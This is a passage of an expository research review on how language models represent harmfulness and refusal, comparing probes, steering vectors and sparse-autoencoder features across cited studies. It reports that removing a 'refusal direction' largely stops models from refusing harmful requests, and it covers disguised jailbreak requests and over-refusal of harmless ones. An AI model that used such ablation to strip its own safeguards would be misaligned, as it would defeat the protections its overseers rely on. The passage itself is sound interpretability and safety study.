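Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a state in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, and took the difference:

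r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

The researchers computed this vector at several layers and token positions and kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones too.

The "refusal direction" is named for the vector's effect, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. The models refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the two averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal. With the vector added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This is only weak evidence that the vector represents harm, because a model that has begun a refusal will probably continue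 with a plausible reason for it, whatever the vector represents.

### The end of the instruction and the end of the template

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate a model's judgment that a request is harmful from its refusal by comparing activations at two token positions. Chat software wraps each instruction in a template, whose last few tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's answer. The two positions are the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. Attention heads can bring information about the whole instruction to either position, but the researchers found that refusal depends heavily on the template tokens.

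They studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then took requests where the model's behaviour was wrong, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which Llama 3 refused, and measured which average each activation h was closer to:

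s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, accepted harmless average)

A positive score means that the request resembles the refused harmful ones.

| Request | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered it | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused it | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

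The activations cluster mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and mainly by refusal at the end of the template. All three models showed this pattern on average, although strong refusal signals appeared only in Llama 2's later layers.

The choice of requests may have contributed to this result. The wrongly refused requests came from a set of harmless questions containing words such as "kill" and "strangle", and the accepted harmless group included other questions from the same set. Similar phrasing could have made the two groups look alike at the end of the instruction, but it doesn't explain why the wrongly refused requests resembled the refused harmful group a few tokens later.

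Averaging s over all layers gives each request a harmfulness score from the first position and a refusal score from the second. In Llama 2, the two scores had a fairly strong positive correlation for requests the model handled correctly. Wrongly refused requests had low harmfulness scores, while many harmful requests the model answered still had positive ones. Some disguised harmful requests that got past the models' safety training also had positive harmfulness scores, but others had negative ones, so the models had apparently not detected the harm.

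### The reply inversion task

The researchers then computed two directions from these groups. The harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction, and the refusal direction is the difference between refused and accepted requests at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, though estimated directions can differ for purely statistical reasons.

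Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Both directions lead to refusal, so this test can't show whether they represent the same thing.

The reply inversion task separates judging harm from refusing by making the model answer a question about the request. The prompt contains a user's request, a question about whether it could cause harm, and an instruction to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. If the model judges the request harmful, it should therefore reply with a word that usually accompanies acceptance. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, it should reply "No".

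Adding either direction should change this answer to "Certainly" if both represent harmfulness, and should leave it at "No" if both only promote refusal words. In Qwen2, the two directions had different effects.

| Steering | Request | Answer without steering | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add harmfulness | Harmless | "No" | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Subtract harmfulness | Harmful | "Certainly" | Shifts to "No" |
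| Add refusal | Harmless | "No" | Mostly stays "No" |
| Subtract refusal | Harmless | "No" | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Subtract refusal | Harmful | "Certainly" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The fourth row is the most informative. An unchanged answer could just mean that the steering was too weak. But subtracting harmfulness from a harmless request should, if anything, make "No" more likely. Subtracting the refusal direction made "Certainly" more likely instead, as one would expect if this direction promotes refusal words.

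Results were similar in Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question, but they may depend on the instruction to say "No" or "Certainly". According to a reply in the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post about the research, steering towards refusal has mixed results without that instruction, and the model sometimes ignores the question and declines the request.

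### Steering at different tokens

The comparison is flawed because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question about harm, but added the refusal direction to every token, including those in the template. This difference in placement might partly explain why the two directions have different effects.

In a closer comparison, reported in an appendix to the paper, the researchers applied each direction only to the instruction in Qwen2. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, whereas the harmfulness direction could change the answer. This supports the view that harmfulness and refusal are represented separately. The missing test is to add the harmfulness direction to the question and template as well. If it then promoted "No", where a direction is applied would explain more of the result.

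A large enough push in almost any direction might also change a one-word answer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the task on newer models. Adding a harm direction changed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of the same strength, and it pushed the answers towards "safe". The causal result therefore has better support in Qwen models than in Llama models.

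### How the separation changes with depth

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later computed the harmfulness and refusal directions from the model's responses as well as from the prompt, averaging over the first 32 response tokens. In layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt and response directions for each concept were similar, but the harmfulness directions were nearly at right angles to the refusal directions. This suggests that token position alone did not separate the original directions, because it should then also have separated the prompt and response directions for the same concept.

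In layer 12, however, all four directions largely shared one axis. This overlap complicates the reply inversion result, because the steering experiments on the earlier models worked best in the middle layers. The researchers found a similar structure in five model families, so the overlap is unlikely to be specific to Llama.

They also trained models so that harmful requests activated both directions together. This reduced the average success rate of attempts to get past the models' safeguards by more than a factor of four in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The training also rewarded explicit refusals, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from linking the two directions.

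*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a clearer separation between judging harm and refusing in a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless requests differed most in layer 9. The change that accompanied refusal grew steadily and was more than five times as large in layer 18 as in layer 11. This change was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer. The effect of adding the harm direction once, in layer 10, faded before the output, so detecting harm may not be enough to produce a refusal.

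That would help explain why models sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests in languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that these models represent the requests as harmful but don't act on that representation.

### One concept twice, or two concepts in sequence

A model might represent "harmful" twice, once to judge a request and once to refuse it. Or it might represent two different concepts in sequence, first "this request is harmful" and then "I should refuse".

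The sequence fits the evidence better. If the state at the end of the template were a second instantiation of "harmful", it would track harmfulness, but it groups wrongly refused harmless requests with harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study by Siu and colleagues that compared harmful and harmless requests, all of which the model had refused. The resulting direction at the end of the template did not always produce refusals. This makes sense if the activations there mainly represent refusal, which the comparison held constant.

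A sequence also explains why the steering effects are asymmetric. Adding the harmfulness direction can make a model report harm and refuse, whereas adding the refusal direction changes the response without reversing the judgment. As in the Spanish example, a late intervention can change one operation and leave another unchanged because the other depends on an earlier state. The harmfulness direction seems to serve both reporting and refusing, which is evidence that the two operations share a representation.

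Further training complicates this account. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests and found that the harmfulness scores barely changed. At the end of the template, the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests still worked as a refusal direction, even though the models now accepted both. The activations there must either retain some information about harmfulness or carry a refusal signal that no longer determines the response.

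A researcher could test the sequence by adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests while holding the refusal component at its original value. If harmfulness causes refusal through that component, the model should still label the requests harmful but no longer refuse them.

### Moral judgment and refusal

A refusal might depend on a broad moral judgment or on a narrower signal of harm. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B with pairs of similar requests, such as one for help with embezzling from an employer and one for help with keeping honest records. The experiment patched activations from one request into the other, but restricted the patch to a few directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. It then measured how much of the full patch's effect remained:

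R(k) = effect of patching k moral directions / effect of the full patch

The table shows the results for 42 pairs, measured along the model's internal directions for moral judgment and refusal.

| Moral directions patched | R(k) for moral judgment | R(k) for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Patching a single harm direction gave 0.33 for refusal, so adding more moral information affected judgment but apparently not refusal. The evidence is weak because the confidence interval for the contrast includes zero. In another test, OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, which leaves little refusal behaviour to explain.

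In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment. Removing the model's refusal direction also reduced its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. In OLMo-3, the same kind of intervention left moral judgment almost unchanged. Refusal can therefore depend on different information in different models, and in some, harmfulness may be part of a broader representation of good and bad.

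### Several kinds of harm and refusal

The harmfulness direction also varies with the type of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hateful, harassing or violent requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other types, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. In the reply inversion task, subtracting the harmfulness direction for this type changed the model's answer to "No" on every request of the same type. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so on only 32%.

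This matters for safeguards based on the harmfulness score. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that often matched or outperformed a dedicated safety classifier. But on an OpenAI moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version caught only 20–51% of harmful texts, depending on the category, until the researchers added examples from that dataset. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a similar weakness in probes for harmful requests. Their accuracy exceeded 98% on familiar data but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, suggesting they had learned superficial patterns. A harmfulness direction may therefore represent the types of harm in the examples used to find it rather than harm in general.

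Refusal directions also vary. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities, and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety-related refusals were more similar to one another, which may be why the refusal directions in Qwen2 were so similar across types of harm. Steering along any of the 11 directions had similar effects on how often the model refused. The paper also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many rarely active features, and found a shared core of refusal features alongside others that affect the style of a refusal.

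According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues also challenged the single-direction view by finding families of directions that can control refusal. Some refusals may not use the usual direction at all. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), the model's representations of harmless requests it wrongly refused overlapped with those of requests it answered. In the 2025 experiments, representations of wrongly refused requests at the end of the template instead resembled those of refused harmful requests.

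The wording of a refusal can also change while the decision stays the same. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tested Gemma-2-9B on questions about itself that it already refused to answer, and added a direction associated with refusing harmful content. The model still refused, but in language typical of refusals about harmful content.

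## Detecting a concept and steering towards it

The harmfulness and refusal directions in the previous section were differences between average activations. Researchers used such differences both to classify requests and to change what the model did. Using one direction for both purposes works best if the direction that detects a concept also steers towards it. In several studies from 2026, the detecting and steering directions differ, sometimes by more than 80°. This could mean that a model recognises a concept with one representation and acts on it with another, but the same angle can also arise when the model represents the concept only once.

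### Two directions from the same activations

Suppose a researcher has a model's activations on positive and negative restaurant reviews. The mean difference between the two groups, Δμ, ignores how much activations vary among reviews with the same sentiment, for example because some are longer or discuss different food. A good probe has to allow for this variation, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. Each diagonal entry of Σ is the variance of one coordinate, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. If the variation follows the same normal distribution in both groups, the direction that separates them best is

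w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, and the probe's score for an activation h is w·h.

In an invented model with two coordinates, the concept raises the first coordinate by 1 and has no effect on the second, so Δμ = (1, 0). The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second, with a correlation of 0.9. The covariance of the two coordinates is 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.09, which gives

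Σ = [1, 0.09; 0.09, 0.01]

Σ⁻¹Δμ ≈ (5.26, −47.4)

The probe points along (1, −9), about 84° from Δμ.

It relies heavily on the second coordinate because that coordinate can be used to estimate the noise in the first. When the second is 0.1 above its average, the first is typically 0.9 too high for reasons unrelated to the concept. Subtracting nine times the second coordinate removes this part of the noise and reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.44. A random text with the concept then scores higher than a random text without it 95% of the time, compared with 76% along Δμ.

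The same vector works poorly for steering. To raise the first coordinate by 1, a researcher would have to add (1, −9), which moves the second coordinate by 90 standard deviations. Real text would never produce such an activation.

So the best detector and the best steering vector are nearly at right angles, although this model has one concept in one coordinate. The angle also depends on the units. If the second coordinate's values were ten times larger, the angle would fall to 42° with no change in what the model represents. With their "causal inner product", Park and colleagues try to choose a geometry in which the two kinds of direction correspond. For a given Δμ, the angle between Δμ and its probe depends only on the noise and can take any value below 90°, so a large angle is not evidence of two instantiations.

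### Between the probe and the mean difference

Real models show a similar pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the probe and the mean difference. They had fewer examples than the activations have dimensions, so Σ had no inverse, and they used

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for the noise, and a very large λ gives back Δμ. They express λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance per dimension.

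The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, the researchers measured how much steering raised the likelihood of a true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured how much more likely the model was to follow "Overall, the experience was" with words such as "great" than with words such as "terrible". Stronger steering changes all of the model's predictions more, so they compared directions at strengths that equally disturbed its predictions on unrelated sentences.

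Detection worked best near λ = τ, where texts with the concept outscored texts without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% along Δμ. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to Δμ. The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. The best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the ranges of near-optimal directions for the two tasks overlapped in four of the 59. The one exception among the 60 was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where steering with Δμ had almost no effect.

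They then asked how much of this a single direction would explain. If the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ, then

effect of w / effect of Δμ ≈ (strength of w / strength of Δμ) × cos(w, Δμ)

where the strengths are those that disturb unrelated predictions equally. Directions at the probe end of the range had cosines of 0.25–0.46 with Δμ, which means angles of about 63–76°, and could be 1.3–1.5 times as strong. The table shows the prediction at λ = τ, close to the best probe. A value of 1 would mean that the direction steers as well as Δμ.

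| Concept | Model | Predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Individual predictions are off by up to a factor of two, but across the whole range of directions they correlate with the measurements at 0.91 or higher in all six cases and correctly locate the region where steering works best. Sadeghi and Becker's main result therefore gives little reason to think that detection and steering use different representations.

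Sentiment looked like a possible exception, largely because the researchers used different texts to compute the directions and to steer. They computed the directions on reviews of up to 120 words and steered on prompts containing only the first 24. With these texts, intermediate directions steered 27–56% better than Δμ. In Llama and Qwen, this gain was larger than the formula predicts, so something at right angles to Δμ must also affect sentiment. When the researchers used the same texts for both steps, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

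Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. A steering vector δ is a change in the activation, so the map M from model A to model B turns it into Mδ. A probe assigns a score to an activation, so transferring it from A to B requires the transpose of the map from B to A. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's detection performance above chance, while transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect. The probe kept more in 11 of 12 comparisons. But the maps fitted the reviews and TruthfulQA answers less well than neutral text, which may account for part of the loss in steering.

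### Recognising an unknown answer and abstaining

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports much more extreme angles for Gemma 2 2B. The angle between the detection and control directions was 0° for output format and about 83° for invented answers to questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Neither figure is the angle between Δμ and its probe.

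The researchers computed the format direction by subtracting the unembedding's row for a code-fence marker from its row for an opening brace. This direction separated prompts that led the model to fence its JSON output from prompts that led to clean JSON. Adding it removed the fence on every query, which none of 100 random directions did. This is good evidence that the direction controls fencing, but the angle between the detection and steering directions is 0° because the same vector was used for both. A direction computed from activations with and without fencing was nearly at right angles to that vector.

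For the invented answers, they built two directions from short lists of words. The detection direction promoted cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and "There" over confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". The refusal direction promoted words such as "No" and "cannot" over words such as "Yes" and "The". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, so the angle between them was 83°.

The lists partly overlap, which may explain the cosine. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", while one promotes "It" and the other suppresses it. If the rows for different words had equal length and were at right angles, these three overlaps alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. The same lists would produce a similar cosine in any model, yet the paper takes the range of 0.12 to 0.20 across four models as evidence that the cosine is not an artefact of word choice.

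Even an accurate 83° would be explained by the fact that "I don't recognise this name" and "I should decline to answer" are different concepts, much like harmfulness and refusal. Galeone and colleagues describe a double dissociation between detecting and acting, based on two models. Gemma detects fake names but often answers anyway, while Llama 3.2 1B refuses although its two directions are also nearly perpendicular. But this compares the default behaviour of two models rather than two interventions on one model.

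The detection direction also had some effect on behaviour. Adding it reduced fabrication on 100 fake names from about 70% to about 40%. On a separate set of harder questions, steering with the direction rotated 15° towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 40% without steering to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for subtler ones. It caused one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. The results for this set don't include a comparison with the unrotated direction. In a smaller test with 20 fake names, all the angles produced refusal rates between 80% and 90%, so the rotation may contribute little.

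The paper rejects the angle between the detection and steering directions as a test of whether steering will work. It found two directions that both separated fake from real names almost perfectly but were about 83° apart, so there is no single detection direction from which to measure that angle.

Sadeghi and Becker studied a related case with real questions. They gave their three models 4,000 questions from PopQA, a dataset of facts about subjects of varying fame, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and five randomly sampled ones. They computed the "unknown" direction as the mean activation on questions where none of the six answers was correct, minus the mean on questions where at least one was.

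They divided wrong answers with no correct alternative by how many of the five samples repeated them, calling an error uncertain if at most two did and confident if at least four did. The table shows how much steering towards "unknown" increased abstention, in percentage points.

| Questions | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
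| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |

A random direction with the same side effect increased abstention on uncertain errors by only 7, 9 and 1 points. So the "unknown" direction does more than disturb answers that were already unstable, but it rarely changes a confident mistake. Steering also didn't reliably help models find the right answer. On questions where a sample had been correct, it fixed 11%, 3% and 3% of the errors, and a random direction fixed about as many.

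For this concept, the probe and the mean difference (Δμ) worked about equally well as steering vectors in two of the three models. In Llama, the probe raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 points, compared with 44 for Δμ. One reason for the similarity may be how the researchers defined "unknown". The models abstained on 68–92% of the questions with no correct answer, so the direction mostly separates questions that lead to abstention from questions that lead to an answer. It may represent the decision to abstain at least as much as the lack of knowledge.

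A probe can also determine when to steer. In Llama, steering only on the questions that the probe flagged reduced the harm to correct answers from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the benefit on uncertain errors. A probe used this way doesn't need to be a good steering vector, because it only has to detect which questions to steer on.

### Values in the question and values in the answer

The directions for detecting and steering a concept come closest to a right angle in research on human values. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) studied 1,255 questions about climate change and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to the future. For each value, they trained a probe in Llama 3.1 8B and computed a contrast direction, which is the mean activation when a prompt tells the model to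 emphasise the value minus the mean with a neutral prompt. The cosine between a value's probe and its contrast direction ranged from 0.01 to 0.09. Two random directions in this space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.01.

The paper concludes that detection and control occupy different subspaces, but its comparison changes the concept, the texts and the statistical method together, and any of the three could produce a small cosine. The probes were trained to detect which questions involve a value, while the contrast directions came from instructions about how to answer. A question can raise social justice without the model adopting an advocate's view. Computing both a probe and a mean difference from the prompts with and without the instruction would remove the differences in concept and texts.

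The steering results also don't fit a sharp division. Pan and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether steered answers emphasised the target value more than unsteered ones, then subtracted the average result for the other three values. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe directions scored 5.8 percentage points on this measure and the contrast directions scored 5.9. In this test, the probe directions, which the paper calls "causally inert", steered about as specifically as the contrast directions.

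Correcting for overlap between the contrast directions raised their score from 5.9 to 14.0. The four directions had cosines of 0.54–0.87 with one another, apparently because every instruction made the model more opinionated, so adding one also emphasised the other values. The correction replaces the steering strengths p, which list how much of each value a user wants, with G⁻¹p, where G is the matrix of dot products between the directions. The combined steering vector then has exactly the requested component along each direction. The most effective vector for one value therefore also depends on which other values a researcher wants to leave unchanged, which is another reason it need not match a probe.

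### Steering vectors with reversed effects

Noise can weaken a probe's steering effect but can't easily reverse it, because a probe Σ⁻¹Δμ always has a positive component along its own Δμ. If behaviour responds only to that component, adding the probe will promote the concept at least a little, so an effect in the opposite direction needs another explanation.

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such effects in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They tested five concepts, including truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking. For each attention head, they computed the mean difference between its outputs on texts with and without the concept, and kept the heads where this vector was a good detector. They then steered each head with its own vector at more than 40 positive and negative strengths.

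Some of these vectors consistently suppressed the concept when added and promoted it when subtracted. In Qwen, for example, one vector detected wealth-seeking with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As the researchers increased the vector's strength, the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily. They used the same vector for detecting and steering, so the angle between the detection and steering directions was zero and the covariance played no part.

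The researchers picked three inverted and three normal vectors for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept (45 of each kind) and confirmed their effects on separate test questions. The results show that inverted vectors exist in every combination, but not how common they are.

The inversion can be detected inside the model before it produces any text. Adding a normal vector in one head moved later heads' outputs along those heads' own mean differences, as though the concept were present, while adding an inverted vector moved them in the opposite direction. A score based on this response correctly classified 81% of the 90 vectors as inverted or normal.

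Torop and colleagues used the score to improve inference-time intervention, a method that steers the heads that detect a concept best. They reversed the vector in any head with a negative score, which improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. These experiments measured open-ended answers, so the inverted vectors are unlikely to be accidents of the multiple-choice questions used to find them.

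Reversed effects therefore survive the objection about noise. Whether they show two instantiations of a concept is another matter. For a small push αv, the change in behaviour is approximately

change ≈ α g·v

where g is the sensitivity of the behaviour to each coordinate. Detection along v depends on Δμ and Σ, but steering depends on g, which is determined by how later layers use the activations.

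Suppose a concept raises the output of head A by 2 and that of head B by 1, so Δμ = (2, 1), and later layers compute A − B, so g = (1, −1). When the concept appears in real text, the result rises by 1. Both heads detect the concept, but increasing B's output alone lowers the result, because B normally offsets part of what A writes. Only increasing A's output promotes the concept. The two heads contribute to a single operation, so B's opposite effect under steering doesn't show that the model detects the concept with one representation and expresses it with another.

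If inverted heads work like B, ablating one should strengthen the concept in the model's answers. If ablation has no effect, the model probably doesn't rely on the head for this behaviour, and the reversal may occur only under steering.

In Galeone and colleagues' experiment, the mean difference between fake and real names separated the names perfectly, but adding it also had a reversed effect, making the model refuse less often. Noise can't explain this either. The vector promotes a mixture of unrelated words, and the researchers suggest that it reflects the structure of the prompts. It may reflect a difference between the two sets of questions that has little to do with whether the model recognises a name.

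### Features that respond and features that act

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, because one set of weights determines when a feature is active and another gives the direction it contributes to the activation. Researchers usually label a feature based on the texts on which it is active, but those texts provide little evidence of what adding its direction will do.

Arad and colleagues measure detection and steering separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025). They apply the unembedding to a feature's direction, which gives the words it should promote. The feature gets a high input score if it is active on those words in a text, and a high output score if steering with it makes the model generate them. Features with high output scores steered much better, while features with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed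 relevant to the concept. The researchers tested only Gemma 2 models, and only one feature at a time.

One of the features that Galeone and colleagues tested in Gemma 2 2B behaves like an input feature. It was active on 88% of the fake names and none of the real ones, but multiplying its activation by up to 50 didn't change how often the model refused.

Choosing features by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour has a similar weakness. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this common method on several tasks and found that the features with the highest scores were not the best set for steering. But it also found that features similar to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. It relates this to feature splitting, in which an autoencoder spreads one concept over several features. Some of the apparent variety among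 these features may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the language model.

Input and output features could be separate representations of one concept, but they could just as well represent different things. One feature might mean "the text has mentioned Paris" and another "say Paris next". The output score doesn't distinguish these cases, because a feature can promote a word without tracking whether the text is about it.

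### Controls that would settle the question

The noise objection has a simple remedy. Multiplying a probe by the covariance matrix turns it back into the activation pattern that it detects. In the two-coordinate example,

Σ(1, −9) = (0.19, 0)

which points along Δμ, so the 84° angle disappears. A researcher who finds a large angle between a probe and a steering vector should compare the steering vector with this pattern instead. The probe and the steering vector should also come from the same texts and token positions. For Pan and colleagues' values, this would show whether anything remains once the question labels and the persona prompts no longer differ.

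If the steering vector still differs from the pattern, the next step is to remove its component along Δμ, steer with the remainder, and compare the effect with that of random directions matched for side effect. A clear effect would show that something other than the estimated concept direction drives the behaviour. It could be another concept, a better estimate of the same concept, or a state that appears only when the model starts to answer.

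A more basic problem with most of these comparisons is that the researcher's probe detects the concept, and the model never has to. The reply inversion task in the previous section was better in this respect, because the model itself had to say whether a request was harmful.

A similar experiment on sentiment would ask the model to classify a review in one condition and to continue it in the other. The researcher would look for a double dissociation between two directions that both track sentiment on new reviews, including ones that avoid words like "great" and "terrible". Such a pair would be evidence of two instantiations of sentiment, whether the angle between the directions was 84° or 20°.

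## Representations that serve many operations at once

Most of the experiments so far looked for interventions that change one operation on a concept and leave another alone. Evidence that operations share a representation requires a single intervention that changes several of them. Damaging the model can also change several operations, so when the intervention replaces one concept with another, each operation has to give the right answer for the new concept.

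### One swap for sixteen questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test of this kind, using prompts that ask for different facts about France, such as its capital, main language and continent. The researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for France and China, the directions that make the model more likely to say those words, at every token position across a band of middle layers. With the same swap for every question, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. A vector that only promoted one answer, such as "Beijing", couldn't have produced all three.

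The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions and four concepts in each category. Every concept was swapped for each of the other three, giving 12 swaps per question and 192 trials across the sixteen questions. A trial succeeded if the right answer for the new concept became the model's top output. This happened on 76 trials (40%), and on 101 (53%) when the swaps were twice as strong.

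Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation contains 5 parts France and 1 part China. A normal swap leaves 1 and 5, but a double-strength swap makes twice the change and leaves −3 and 9. Ordinary text about China may never produce such an activation, so the 101 successes are weaker evidence about what the model normally does.

The swaps failed mainly when the original concept was only weakly present, as measured by the cosine similarity between the unmodified residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector. Countries had the highest similarity and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly.

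This pattern follows largely from how a swap works. As with the character counts, exchanging two weak coordinates barely changes the activation, regardless of what the model uses to answer. The correlation therefore shows only that the test was more informative for strongly present concepts, not that those concepts are more widely shared.

As mentioned earlier, the model may either process small numbers like those in the number words outside the J-space or represent them along directions that the J-lens misses. The lens can find some numbers. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readouts showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, and patching experiments confirmed that the model used them at those depths. But the model had to compute those numbers, whereas the swap test used small numbers already in the prompt.

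A researcher could estimate the number directions without the J-lens by averaging activations over many prompts about three of something, doing the same for five, and then swapping the resulting vectors in all four questions. If every answer changed, the model would have a shared representation of small numbers that the J-lens had missed. If each answer changed only when the vectors were computed from similar questions, the model would probably represent the number separately for each kind of question.

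### What a success rate near half can mean

A success rate of about 50% could come from a partly shared representation or from an imperfect method. The invented figures below show how the two cases would differ on four questions about countries.

| Question | Partly shared representation | Fully shared representation, unreliable swap |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100% | 50% |
| Language | 100% | 50% |
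| Continent | 0% | 50% |
| Currency | 0% | 50% |

Both columns average 50%. In the first, two operations use the swapped vector and two use something else. In the second, all four use it, but the swap works for only half of the pairs of countries. The overall count of 76 out of 192 can't distinguish these cases. The differences between categories can't either, because each category had its own questions as well as its own concepts. To tell the cases apart, a researcher can check whether, within a category, the swap works for the same pair of countries on some questions and fails on others.

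The two-step questions, such as the one about the spider's legs, give a rough idea of how often the method fails for other reasons. On a set of 50, swapping the unstated middle step produced the expected answer on 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Each trial tested one concept in one operation, so differences in representation between operations can't explain the failures, which made up at least 30% of trials in each model. If all 48 number-word trials in the sixteen-question test are counted as failures, the other categories succeeded on 76 of 144 trials, or 53%. Much of the shortfall could therefore come from the method.

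The success rate also depends on how researchers estimate the directions. On two-step questions, directions from the J-lens changed the answer substantially more often than those from two earlier methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. A better method than the J-lens might raise the rate further.

The researchers used the model's weights to measure how strongly the next feed-forward block responds to a direction, compared with a random direction of the same length. In the middle layers, blocks responded up to about 10 times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions, but they responded to the output directions of single neurons about as strongly as to a random direction. J-lens vectors also connected to more neurons than other directions did, as one would expect if many circuits use them. However, in some layers the blocks responded even more strongly to certain sparse autoencoder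 features that lie close to the J-space. The researchers take this as a sign that J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses.

Timing could explain other failures. The prompt names France, so early layers may retrieve Paris before the swap begins, much as a model can retrieve "basketball" at Michael Jordan's name. The model would then still give Paris as the capital, even if it used the same representation of France for this question as for the others. Starting the swap at different layers would show whether it stops affecting some answers at earlier layers than others.

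The successful swaps are still good evidence that the model uses a common direction to answer several questions about a country. They do not show that it does so for every such question, and they do not settle the case of small numbers.

### An English word and a Chinese answer

Languages can also share a representation. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the antonym of 小 (small), and it answered 大 (big). In the middle layers, the J-lens readouts contained the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 (long).

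The new answer was still in Chinese, so the swap changed the concept without changing the language. The word "Chinese" also appeared in the readouts, which suggests that the model represents the answer's language separately. The patching experiments by Feucht and colleagues also changed a word's meaning without changing the language of the answer.

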